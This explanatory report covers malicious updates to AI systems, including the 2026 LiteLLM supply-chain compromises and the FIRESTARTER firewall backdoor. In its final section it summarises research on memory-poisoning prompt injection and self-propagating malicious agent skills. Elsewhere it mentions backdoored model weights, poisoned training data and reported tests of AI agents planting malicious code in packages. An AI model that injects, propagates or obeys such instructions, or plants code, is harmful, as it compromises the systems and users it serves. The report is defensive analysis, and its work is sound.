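# Malicious updates to AI systems and how to check whether a system is clean

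## The parts of an AI system, how they are updated, and what clean means

A malicious update is a harmful change to a computer system that arrives by a route the system's owner trusts. Ordinary software has had this problem for decades. AI systems have it too, and in new forms, because some of what they receive is not program code. It includes model files of many gigabytes, which nobody can read line by line, and text that directs a model much as code directs a processor.

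An update channel is the route by which new code, model files, settings or data reach a system, including the accounts, keys and servers involved. Someone who steals the password to a publisher's upload account has therefore compromised the channel, even if every file on the publisher's machines is still good.

The definitions of malware that NIST, the US standards institute, collects in its glossary differ in wording, but nearly all of them describe programs, software or firmware made to harm a system or its data. These definitions fit a program that steals passwords, but they poorly fit a set of numbers that makes a model write sabotaged code, or a paragraph of English that instructs an agent to send files to a stranger. It is safer to use "malware" only for code and to refer to malicious instructions and model backdoors separately.

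A backdoor is hidden behaviour, in code or in a model, that appears only under a condition its author chose, called the trigger. Persistence is the ability of malicious code to remain or return after a restart, an update or a cleaning attempt. In an alert about two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library in March 2026, NHS Digital described code that survived reboots and ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if the program did not use LiteLLM.

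### The layers, from the bottom up

Firmware is the software on a device's own chips that starts the device and controls it. AI servers have more of it than most servers, since each graphics processor or other accelerator brings its own firmware and driver. In the joint guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, cyber security agencies of eight countries, including New Zealand's NCSC, point to this extra exposure. They advise owners to accept only drivers and firmware that carry a digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key approved the file. Hardware makers release firmware updates at irregular intervals, and an administrator usually decides when to install them. Operating system patches come more often, and many machines install them automatically. Malware in firmware or a driver can be a rootkit, which alters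 what the infected machine reports about itself. Every check that runs on the machine depends on those reports, so it can miss the rootkit.

The libraries and the serving software, which loads a model and answers requests to it, change quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, took in 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Since November 2025, the project has aimed to publish a release every two weeks. A release candidate has to pass the full test suite, a speed benchmark and an evaluation of the model's accuracy. These checks are meant to catch faults, so malicious code that didn't affect the test results, the speed or the model's answers would pass all of them.

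A vLLM installation also includes third-party libraries. Luu describes how a test could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no related change to vLLM's own code, because the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library vLLM depends on, without notice. vLLM's developers now pin the dependencies of its testing system. They specify an exact version of every library, including indirect dependencies, and move to new versions only deliberately.

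A gateway library passes requests from a company's applications to its models. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway library with a stable release every week. According to LiteLLM's *Release Cycle*, each release candidate gets a manual review, about a week with early testers, and then a second round of manual testing. Nightly builds go to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, after only automated tests. LiteLLM recommends that production users pin a stable version. The container tag "latest" moves automatically, so users who follow it receive each new stable image, according to LiteLLM's *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026). But in June 2026 LiteLLM limited active support to its four newest stable lines, so at one line a week, a pinned version loses support after about a month. LiteLLM is pausing that rule during a one-month trial of long-term support.

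The tools on a build server are also a channel, even though customers never receive them. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM to an unpinned security scanner in the project's build service.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. The model file stores these weights and may also hold other content. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that describe a model as data from formats that store program objects, such as Python's pickle. Loading a pickle file without restrictions can run any code its author put there. Using a data format lowers this risk but does not remove it. The paper reports six previously unknown flaws in loading mechanisms that their makers had promoted as security-oriented, and each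 flaw let a crafted file run code.

Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models, hosted more than 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues counted. Each is stored in a Git repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. The publisher can update a model at any time by adding a commit, an entry in that history, and the user may never notice. If the user's program doesn't name a commit, the loader takes whatever is on the "main" branch that day. Naming a version tag is not much safer, because someone who controls the repository can point the same tag at different files. *B615*, a rule in the Python code checker Bandit, flags downloads that name only a branch or a tag. By default, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* raises an error if a model has no pinned revision.

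The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and permission to act. It can be extended with add-ons. A skill is a set of instructions or code that the model can use, and a hook is a command that runs automatically at a set event, such as when a session starts or a file is edited. A plug-in is a package that can hold both. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the harness launches a hook's command itself, and that the model doesn't choose the command and may not see it. This matters a good deal for checking, because even a well-behaved model cannot refuse the command.

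Plug-ins come from marketplaces, which are catalogues that anyone can set up. Anthropic documents how plug-ins update in Claude Code, its coding agent. After a session starts, the agent waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, then checks for new versions and writes them to disk. The user then sees a notice to reload, or the new version loads at the next launch. Automatic updates are on by default for Anthropic's own marketplaces and off for third-party ones, but an administrator can turn them on for a whole organisation. Plug-ins run with all the user's privileges. Before first installing a plug-in, the user can review a list of its hooks and skills. When a plug-in was updated, however, Li and colleagues found that Claude Code loaded newly added hooks without asking for confirmation of each one. Approval of one version therefore carries over to whatever the next version contains.

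Many harnesses also keep a memory, which consists of notes from one session that the model reads in the next. The agent updates this memory as it works, partly from web pages and documents that strangers wrote, and often nobody reviews the result. Engineers and administrators write the settings. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can be shared with its source code, so a colleague's edit can prompt the whole team to install a new marketplace.

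The last layer is data for retraining. Companies that adapt a model keep datasets for the next round of training, often in one place, and keep adding data from users, suppliers or the web. A malicious record affects the model only when someone trains on it, which may be months after it arrived. Its effect is then part of the weights, where the record itself can't be found.

### Code, instructions and weights

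These layers carry malicious content in different forms, and a check that works on one form can be useless on another.

Code is what the processor runs: firmware, libraries, hooks, and any program inside a model file. An analyst can read it, compare it with the original, or run it in isolation. A scanner can also check it against detection patterns, which are descriptions of known malware.

Instructions are text the model reads, such as the contents of a skill, a note in memory, or the description of a tool, and they do not execute. A sentence asking an agent to copy a file to an outside server may be innocent in one company and theft in another, and whether the agent obeys depends on the model and on what else it has read. A scanner made for code therefore has little evidence for judging whether an instruction is malicious.

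The weights store a model's behaviour as billions of numbers rather than as text that someone could inspect, and no single number is the backdoor. The practical way to look for a backdoor is to test what the model does or study its internal activity while it runs. The guidance from New Zealand's NCSC also covers malware that is cut into pieces and hidden among the weights. This resembles a backdoor in the weights but is a matter of code, since the pieces do nothing until a program reassembles and runs them. The model's answers may be entirely normal throughout.

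One download often contains more than one of these forms. A plug-in can include a hook (code) and a skill (instructions), and a model file can include both weights and a program that runs when the file is loaded. Someone who reports checking "the model" or "the plug-in" should be able to say which of these parts they checked.

### An example system

An invented company with fairly ordinary habits has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from Hugging Face and serves it with vLLM on its own machines. Its applications reach the model through a LiteLLM gateway, which the company rebuilds weekly, installing LiteLLM from PyPI each time without specifying a version. Its engineers use a coding agent that sends requests through the same gateway. An administrator has turned on automatic updates for every plug-in marketplace the company uses. The company is saving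 conversations for a planned fine-tuning run (further training on its own data) but has not yet done the run, so the weights should still be exactly the ones the publisher released.

| Part | What arrives | Who issues it | How often | Who approves it at the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware and accelerator drivers | Firmware image, driver | Hardware makers | Irregularly | An administrator |
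| Operating system | Security patches | Operating system vendor | Whenever there is a fix | Nobody; patches install themselves |
| vLLM | New release | vLLM project | About every two weeks | An engineer, who decides when to upgrade |
| Libraries under vLLM and LiteLLM | New version of any of them | Many separate maintainers | Any day | Nobody; each build takes the newest version allowed |
| LiteLLM | New stable release on PyPI | LiteLLM | Weekly | Nobody; the weekly rebuild takes the newest |
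| Build tools | New version of a test tool or scanner | Many separate maintainers | Any day | Nobody |
| Model files | New commit on "main" | The model's publisher | Irregularly | Nobody; the loader follows the branch |
| Coding agent | New version of the harness | The agent's vendor | Whenever the vendor releases one | Nobody; the agent updates itself |
| Plug-ins, with their skills and hooks | New version in a marketplace | Plug-in authors | Any day; the agent looks after each start | Nobody after the first installation |
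| Memory and settings | New or altered lines | The agent, engineers, administrators | Any working session | A reviewer for shared settings, nobody for memory |
| Saved conversations | New records | Users | Continuously | Whoever assembles the training set |

In seven of the eleven rows, nobody at the company looks at a change before it takes effect. Most of those seven come from convenient defaults that nobody there decided on.

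### Three senses of "clean"

Suppose the company's security officer reports that the system is clean. The report could mean any of three things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

"Clean" could mean that a search of stated places, on a stated date, for a stated list of detection patterns and other traces of known attacks found no match. It could also mean that each component of the system matches a trusted reference, which is a copy or fingerprint believed to be good for reasons independent of the system under test. The fingerprint is normally a hash, a short number computed from a file's contents that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes. The most ambitious meaning is that the system does nothing malicious on any input, including inputs nobody has thought to try.

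After its compromise, LiteLLM audited its earlier releases and published the results in its *Security Update* (2026), with separate columns for two of these meanings. "Clean of IOCs" means that a scan found no indicators of compromise, the traces this attack was known to leave. "Matches Git" means that the published package matches the public source code. Neither column shows whether the source code itself is free of malicious code, but LiteLLM states separately that none reached its main branch.

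A system can pass a search for known signs of an attack and still fail a comparison with the public source. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the attackers put malicious code in a file that is normally part of the package. The only suspicious file name on LiteLLM's list of indicators belonged to a file that first appeared in the next version, 1.82.8. An owner of 1.82.7 who searched the disk for that name would have found nothing and could truthfully have reported that, although network logs or the version number would have revealed the compromise. LiteLLM also added a second hostile web domain to the list on 26 March, two days after the attack. A comparison with the public source would have worked without a list, because the attackers altered the uploaded packages but not the repository.

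A system can also pass the comparison but fail on behaviour. Suppose someone added poisoned examples to the training data of the example company's model, and the publisher released the model in good faith. The company downloads the file and finds that its hash matches the publisher's, but both copies contain the backdoor. According to guidance from New Zealand's NCSC, hashes and digital signatures verify a file's integrity against its source but cannot detect changes made before publication.

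The three meanings also can't be ranked so that meeting a stronger one guarantees meeting the weaker ones. For example, an engineer's harmless local fix makes a component differ from its reference, so the comparison raises a false alarm, meaning that it flags a harmless item. A check can also pass a malicious item, which is called a miss. The planned fine-tuning run will legitimately change the weights, so the publisher's hash will no longer apply and the company will need its own reference.

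Whichever sense of "clean" the security officer means, it applies only to particular versions at a particular time. With the settings in the table, the coding agent's plug-ins may change within ten minutes of someone next opening it.

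## How malicious code gets into an update

An update to a library such as LiteLLM goes through five places between its author and the machine that runs it. Developers keep the source code in a repository, usually on the website GitHub. A build service, which runs scripts on rented machines, tests the code and packs it into installable files. A publishing account uploads those files to a registry such as PyPI. The user's installer then downloads them, often on a schedule and unsupervised.

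To trace an update, an investigator goes through these places in order and lists who could change the output of each. The list has to include programs as well as people, because programs do much of the work and log in with tokens. A token is a long random string that serves as a password, so anyone who copies it gets the same access as its owner.

### Who can change an update at each step

The list for the repository begins with the people who are allowed to merge changes into the main branch. Many projects require a second person to approve each change, but an organisation's owners can usually turn that rule off, so the list should have a separate entry for their accounts and tokens.

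Attacks through the build service are harder to trace. Its scripts download test tools and scanners, and whoever controls one of those tools can run code on the build machine. Outsiders can sometimes run code there too. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) mentions attackers who injected commands through the title of a proposed change or the name of a branch. The harm such code can do depends on which passwords and tokens the machine holds while the code runs.

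Some projects publish with a long-lived token, which works until somebody revokes it. PyPI recommends using Trusted Publishers instead, where the registry issues a short-lived token to an approved release workflow (the script that builds and uploads a new version). A thief has little time to use that token before it expires, but an attacker who controls the workflow can publish without stealing one.

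PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and works with outside researchers who scan packages and report malware, so a new version may have many users before anyone examines it. Other registries hold Docker images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run. For these, the investigator also has to find out who can move a label such as "latest" from one image to another.

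At the last step, the installer uses its version rule to choose which version to install. The example company rebuilds its gateway every week with the newest LiteLLM on PyPI, so anyone who can publish a LiteLLM version can run code on that gateway if the version is still on PyPI when the rebuild starts.

Every tool that the build service downloads has its own repository, build service and publishing account, so the trace also has to cover those. In March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM through a tool that its build service downloaded.

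### The Trivy breach and the March compromise of LiteLLM

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also took over 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step for running Trivy in GitHub's build service. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the altered tags pointed to the malicious release. A project that asked for an older version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious one.

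A scanner is a rewarding target because of where it runs. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs points out that TeamPCP chose tools that run in environments that probably contain valuable credentials.

LiteLLM was exposed partly because it ran Trivy on CircleCI, a commercial build service, without pinning Trivy's version. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further causes. All build steps shared one environment, and that environment held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries as fixed values. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it needed only to read the code it was scanning. Dholakia and Jaff present this as their understanding three days after the attack, and PyPI later gave the same cause.

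At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, someone uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release workflow. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that neither version had a matching GitHub release, and the public source did not contain the malicious code.

The malicious code searched for SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines, and could install a backdoor that regularly checked for more programs to download. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded the altered file, while in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started.

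That second method exposed the attack. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, had just installed the package when his machine ran out of memory, because the malware started a new Python process, which ran the malware again, which started another process, and so on. Snyk calls this an unintended side effect. Without the attackers' mistake, the theft would have been much less noticeable and would have gone on longer, though it's hard to guess how much longer.

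PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that report, and puts the total exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI is the registry that received the upload and imposed the quarantine. The difference matters when checking old logs, because a machine that installed the newest version at noon UTC was safe by LiteLLM's figure but not by PyPI's.

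Many owners may have used the scripts in LiteLLM's notice, which a user contributed, to find build jobs that installed either version. By default, the scripts search only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC on the day they are run. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes, counted from 10:39, means the packages were available until about 13:11. An owner who ran an unedited script on the day of the attack and got "No matches found" had not searched almost half an hour of that period. An owner who ran it a day later would have searched the wrong day.

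The download figures conflict too. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads, while PyPI counted over 119,000. PyPI calculated from LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute that 40 to 50 per cent of all installs were taking whatever version was newest. Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one build server may download a package dozens of times.

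The extent of the harm became clearer in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. The company linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies and did not take the malicious packages from PyPI. The example company's exposure would have depended on when its weekly rebuild ran. If the rebuild began at a random moment, the chance of it falling within a 152-minute window was about 1.5 per cent.

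### How one stolen account leads to another

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, some with names that resemble popular ones, and the attacker has to hope that somebody installs them. PyPI distinguishes this malware from the March attack, which put malicious code into a package that was already widely used. This kind of attack can spread, because the malware collects credentials from developers' machines and the attackers use some of them to publish malicious versions of other packages, which reach more developers.

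According to Datadog Security Labs, TeamPCP's campaign went through Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. On 27 March, three days after attacking LiteLLM, TeamPCP attacked telnyx, a library for telephone services. The malicious versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI has a group of trusted reporters whose reports carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine. Their reports triggered one here, but the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, a longer delay than for LiteLLM.

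A package worm spreads automatically by finding a developer's publishing token and using it to release infected versions of that developer's packages. The attacker doesn't need to choose each target, so the number of affected packages can grow quickly. LiteLLM reported that in the May 2026 wave, which researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, attackers published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them the library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected by that wave because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the library.

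A malicious release of the Tensorlake package on 8 October 2026 also spread through stolen publishing accounts. Defenders found it about 11 minutes after release. Its code took destructive action when a victim revoked a stolen token, which is the usual first step after a theft.

The attacker may also be an AI agent. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, each reported tests in which agents tried to place malicious code in software packages. The Institute's tests took place in a simulation.

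### The October compromise of LiteLLM

By October, LiteLLM had added protections to its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private repository for releases, Trusted Publishers, digitally signed Docker images, version tags that nobody could move, and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. Even so, on 21 October LiteLLM's own release workflow built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

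*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack back to 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file containing a master key to a public LiteLLM repository. The key gave access to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. LiteLLM soon noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

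The platform needed a GitHub token, and the one it had belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried all of that person's rights. LiteLLM could have given the platform a service account that could only propose changes. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token. GitHub normally requires users to repeat their second login factor before sensitive actions, but not when they use that kind of token.

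The attacker now had owner-level access to every repository and used it to collect more tokens. The attacker added commits to branches of internal repositories, which made the build service run workflows that sent out any secrets the workflows could access. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and looked there mainly for keys to AI models. A stolen key is valuable because its owner pays for the use.

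Next, the attacker tried to make the release workflow take its source from a different repository, "Berri-AI/litellm", whose name differs from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. The attacker couldn't get the change approved, because very few people were allowed to approve changes in the workflow's repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rules and pushed the change.

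A release also needed a separate approval. Until a few days earlier, the approval had to come from the account on the office laptop. LiteLLM then relaxed this requirement to get bug fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Jensen and Wang argue that the relaxed rule was not decisive, since an owner's token could have removed the requirement anyway. This is probably right, but removing it would have left another suspicious entry in the logs, and they believe the attacker used separate accounts to avoid such entries.

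Publication began at 11:39 UTC. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes. LiteLLM's staff learnt of it shortly before 13:00, when it was not yet six in the morning for them. The malicious package was on PyPI until 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry.

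The code stole much the same data as in March, plus saved browser logins and the login files of coding agents such as Claude and Codex. It also tried to read the AI provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database. As before, it ran whenever Python started, so an administrator searching for it with a Python tool would run it again. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

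The same article cites a figure of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, which the security company Wiz took from a public download database. The figure excludes Docker images. LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, according to Help Net Security. On those numbers, roughly a fifth of installs during the attack were of the malicious version, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have pinned their versions after March, but the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different counts.

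### What LiteLLM had and had not fixed

The March attackers uploaded from outside with a stolen PyPI credential. Trusted Publishers made that much harder, and the October attacker did not attempt it. But LiteLLM had strengthened the release workflow without equally protecting the accounts that could change the workflow. Build workflows could still read powerful tokens, although Dholakia and Jaff had promised in March to keep fewer secrets in the build environment. An experimental tool held an owner's token, and a key that LiteLLM knew was public still worked more than four months later.

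In March, users of the official Docker image were safe, but many who installed from PyPI were not. A company that moved to Docker for that reason and followed the "latest" label would have received the malicious image in the October attack.

The image also had a valid digital signature, because LiteLLM's own workflow had signed it. This put the signing key under suspicion, so LiteLLM replaced it on 23 October. On 15 November, the project stopped using a stored signing key, so there is no longer one to steal. But an attacker who controls the workflow, as in October, could presumably still get a malicious release signed.

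Two pieces of public evidence did show the fraud. LiteLLM's official source for 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so comparing the package with the source would have revealed a mismatch, as in March. According to the security company Socket, the Docker image's build records listed "Berri-AI/litellm" as its source. Anyone who compared that name with the genuine one, character by character, could have seen the extra hyphen.

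The table compares the three attacks whose timing is known in detail. The October release has two rows because the registries removed it at different times.

| Malicious release | What the attacker controlled | How the attacker got in | Time exposed | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, PyPI, 24 March | Publishing account | Malicious Trivy read the credentials during a build | 2 h 32 min | A researcher's machine ran out of memory |
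| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, PyPI, 27 March | Publishing account | A publishing token leaked through Trivy | 3 h 42 min | Somebody reported it to PyPI after 1 h 45 min |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, PyPI, 21 October | Repository and release workflow | An unrevoked master key led to an owner's GitHub token | 1 h 44 min | Security companies spotted it within six minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, Docker images, 21 October | Repository and release workflow | The same | Up to 2 h 34 min | The same |

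Outsiders found the October release far sooner than the March one, but it stayed on PyPI for only 48 minutes less. The October attack also reached the official Docker images, some of which stayed up for more than two and a half hours. Most of the delay in October came after the discovery, in the time it took for the warning to reach LiteLLM and for its staff to reach the registries.

The first public explanation of an attack may also be wrong. On 22 October, Help Net Security reported LiteLLM's suspicion that the attacker had entered an internal gateway through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in its logs. A day later, Jensen and Wang instead attributed the attack to the leaked master key. Had LiteLLM acted only on its first theory, it could have patched the gateway and left the master key working. Instead, it revoked every token for every internal system and outside service,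 including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached.

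## Where malicious code survives the next update

Replacing a malicious LiteLLM release with a good one could take a few minutes, but it didn't remove the separate backdoor that the March malware could install, and the attackers still had the stolen passwords.

Malicious code can outlast the component that brought it in for any of four reasons:

- The code sits in a layer that the update does not replace.
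- It has placed a second copy somewhere else.
- The attacker holds credentials and can simply come back.
- The system's own memory or learning process writes the code or instruction back.

An attacker may hide code in several of these places at once. Each needs a different search, so an owner should work out which places the attacker could have reached before concluding that an update has removed the malicious code.

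### FIRESTARTER, a backdoor below the patched software

FIRESTARTER is a backdoor for Cisco firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The case did not involve AI, but an AI server has the same weakness: an update replaces one layer of software and leaves the layer below it unchanged. Both the investigators and the manufacturer published detailed analyses of the backdoor, which is rare.

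CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, found the backdoor after noticing suspicious connections on another federal agency's firewall. *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026), a joint report by CISA and the UK's NCSC, dates the break-in to early September 2025. The intruders probably got in through one or both of two flaws in the firewall software. They first installed a tool called LINE VIPER, then added FIRESTARTER to keep their access. Cisco released patches for both flaws later that month, and the affected agency installed them. In March 2026 the intruders used FIRESTARTER to return without needing the flaws, and installed LINE VIPER again.

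The patches failed to remove FIRESTARTER because, according to a Cisco advisory (2026), its persistence mechanism was in the base operating system that the firewall software runs on.

Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, explains how the backdoor also survived restarts. While the firewall is running, FIRESTARTER stays in memory and attaches itself to the firewall's main process. An ordinary restart begins with a signal for running programs to finish. When FIRESTARTER receives that signal, it writes a copy of itself to disk and adds the copy to the list of programs that run at startup. After the restart, the copy loads into memory, restores the original list and deletes its own file. CISA found that it also restores the list's old timestamp.

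An investigator who examines the disk of a running firewall may therefore find nothing wrong. CISA's main check is to capture the device's memory and search it. Monitoring the logs doesn't help much, because the malware produces no log entries that standard monitoring would pick up. Cisco also suggests looking for a running process with a particular name, but warns that this check would miss the malware if the attackers changed the name. The check can also raise a false alarm, because a legitimate process with the same name sometimes gets stuck on these devices.

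Pulling out the power cable while the device is running removes the FIRESTARTER backdoor, because the backdoor never receives the termination signal that triggers it to save itself. The normal shutdown command doesn't work because it sends the same signal as a restart.

The official advice on how to remove FIRESTARTER is inconsistent. CISA says unplugging the device is the only way to remove the malware's persistence. Cisco strongly recommends reimaging, which means erasing the device and reinstalling its software, and treats unplugging as a stopgap because a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. Talos says that on some devices an administrator can forcibly end the malicious process and then restart. Given how the backdoor works, all three methods should remove it, so CISA's claim looks too strong. Reimaging is the best option for an owner who has the time, since it can also remove other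 things the intruders left on the disk, even if nobody has found them.

FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, told cloud providers to check their internet-facing firewalls of the affected types, patch them and then unplug them, even if the check found no sign of compromise. Cutting the power removes the backdoor but also destroys the best evidence that it was there. CISA required federal agencies to capture the memory before any restart, patch or power cut.

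CISA had seen FIRESTARTER on only one device in actual use, so the case is weak evidence of how common such backdoors are. But it shows that a device with the right patches can stay open to intruders for about half a year. Attackers can also hide below the base operating system. EPA's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices*, an alert from the US environmental regulator to water companies, describes an earlier method from the same campaign. The attackers altered the firewall's read-only memory, which let them keep their access through restarts and system upgrades. Reimaging the disk would presumably not have removed that change.

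Each vLLM upgrade at the example company replaces vLLM and some of the libraries it uses, but leaves the accelerator drivers, operating system and firmware unchanged. Malicious code in any of these could tamper with the new vLLM as soon as it started. Similarly, a backdoor in a model's weights can survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights rather than training new ones from scratch.

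### Second copies and stolen credentials

Malware can also persist in ordinary places that nobody thinks of as part of the infected component. Suppose one of the example company's plug-ins turns out to be malicious and an engineer removes it. The plug-in's hooks could have changed any file the engineer could change, including the coding agent's settings and the programs that start at login. Removing the plug-in deletes its own folder but leaves those changes in place.

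An owner who has read the reports on FIRESTARTER knows which layer to replace, but a second copy could be anywhere the malicious code had permission to write. The search should start from a list of those permissions and include any other machines the code could reach. It should also cover backups and container images, because restoring one made during the infection can bring the malware back months later.

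An attacker with stolen credentials can return without leaving any code behind. The FIRESTARTER intruders could do this too, because LINE VIPER gave them access to the firewall's entire configuration, including administrators' passwords, certificates and private keys. They connected through accounts that the agency no longer used but had not deleted. Cisco therefore advises owners of a compromised firewall to distrust every part of its configuration and to replace all passwords, certificates and keys. If an owner reimaged the firewall and then loaded the saved configuration, the operating system would match Cisco's copy, but the intruders would still know the passwords.

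The example company's gateway poses a similar risk because it stores keys for AI providers. If it had installed a malicious LiteLLM release, the next weekly rebuild might well have removed the code. But the stolen keys would keep working until someone revoked them, just as LiteLLM's own master key kept working until it was revoked. With the malicious code gone, a scan of the gateway could not reveal the theft.

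### Agents that write it back

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that put a backdoor into each new version of itself that it built. AI agents have made this kind of self-reproducing infection more common, because many of them save what they have read or written and use it again.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested whether an agent's memory could keep a malicious instruction active after the task in which the agent first read it. The researchers built web-browsing agents on two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The attacker could publish web pages but had no access to the agents. The agents first did harmless tasks that led them to a page containing hidden instructions, and their normal memory process could save what they read. They then did 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. The researchers recorded whether the instruction was still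 in memory and whether the agent carried it out, and averaged the results over three runs.

Some of the agents had a rolling memory, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Instructions from four standard attacks disappeared from this memory as new text came in. The researchers' own attack made the agent write the instruction down again each time, and the instruction remained in memory in 100 per cent of rounds.

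Other agents had a database and retrieved the entries that seemed most relevant to the current task. After 300 rounds of exposure, a database of 3,000 entries held about 240 copies of the researchers' instruction, compared with about 100 for the standard attacks. The copies made up less than a tenth of the database, but they were worded to seem relevant to many subjects, so when an agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious.

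The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent saved its experience. If the agent kept the raw history, the attack succeeded in about 77 per cent of rounds. If it kept only its reflections or a condensed set of lessons, the rate fell to between 3 and 15 per cent, because condensing often discarded the instruction. Yang and colleagues do not accept this as a defence. If the rounds were independent, even a 3 per cent rate would mean a 46 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 rounds. The true chance may be lower, since an instruction lost from memory can't return unless the agent reads it again.

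Three defences that changed the wording of the agent's prompt reduced the success rate by only 10 to 15 points, leaving it above 60 per cent. One of them marked web pages as text that the agent must never obey, but it did not mark entries retrieved from memory, so it did not cover instructions that had passed from a page into memory. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory entry came from and checking any action that a retrieved entry has influenced.

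These were simple agents built for the experiment, and 20 rounds is short compared with months of office use. The paper also describes attacks on a medical agent and a shopping agent as illustrations, without success rates. It does not study attackers who adapt to stronger defences, leaving that for future work.

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write their own tools and keep them in a library for later tasks. The paper calls these tools skills, but they are all programs, unlike the written instructions that Claude Code also calls skills. The library began with 232 harmless skills and eight malicious ones. For each of 153 programming tasks based on real GitHub issues, the agent retrieved the five skills that best matched the task, read them and wrote a new one. It could not run the retrieved skills directly.

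The agent did not need to run the planted skills to copy their malicious code. Across six models, it copied the code into its own new skill on 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of tasks, adding 31 to 64 malicious skills to the library. Nearly all the copies then ran and contacted the server that stood in for the attacker's. The planted skills included features designed to encourage copying, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the malicious code on 11.1 per cent of tasks when the researchers removed those features.

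The researchers then tested whether deleting the eight original skills would stop the spread. They deleted the skills after the first round and ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with skills the agent had written.

| Model | What happened after the originals were deleted |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Copying rose to 68 per cent of tasks by the fifth round |
| Gemma-4 | Rose by about five points, to 29.4 per cent |
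| Devstral | Held steady |
| GPT-OSS | Declined slowly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Fell back to its baseline at once |
| MiniMax | Fell back to its baseline at once |

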